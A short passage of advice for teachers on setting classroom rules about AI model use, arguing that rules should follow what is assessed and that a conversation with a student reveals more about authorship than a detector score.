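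In a class, the rule should depend on what the teacher is assessing. A biology teacher may not mind if a model corrects the spelling in a lab report, but spelling is part of what students learn in a Spanish class. A teacher who doubts that an essay is a student's own work will usually learn more from a ten-minute conversation about it than from a detector score. The teacher should let a student who finds speaking difficult answer in writing instead, in the room and with whatever help they normally have.
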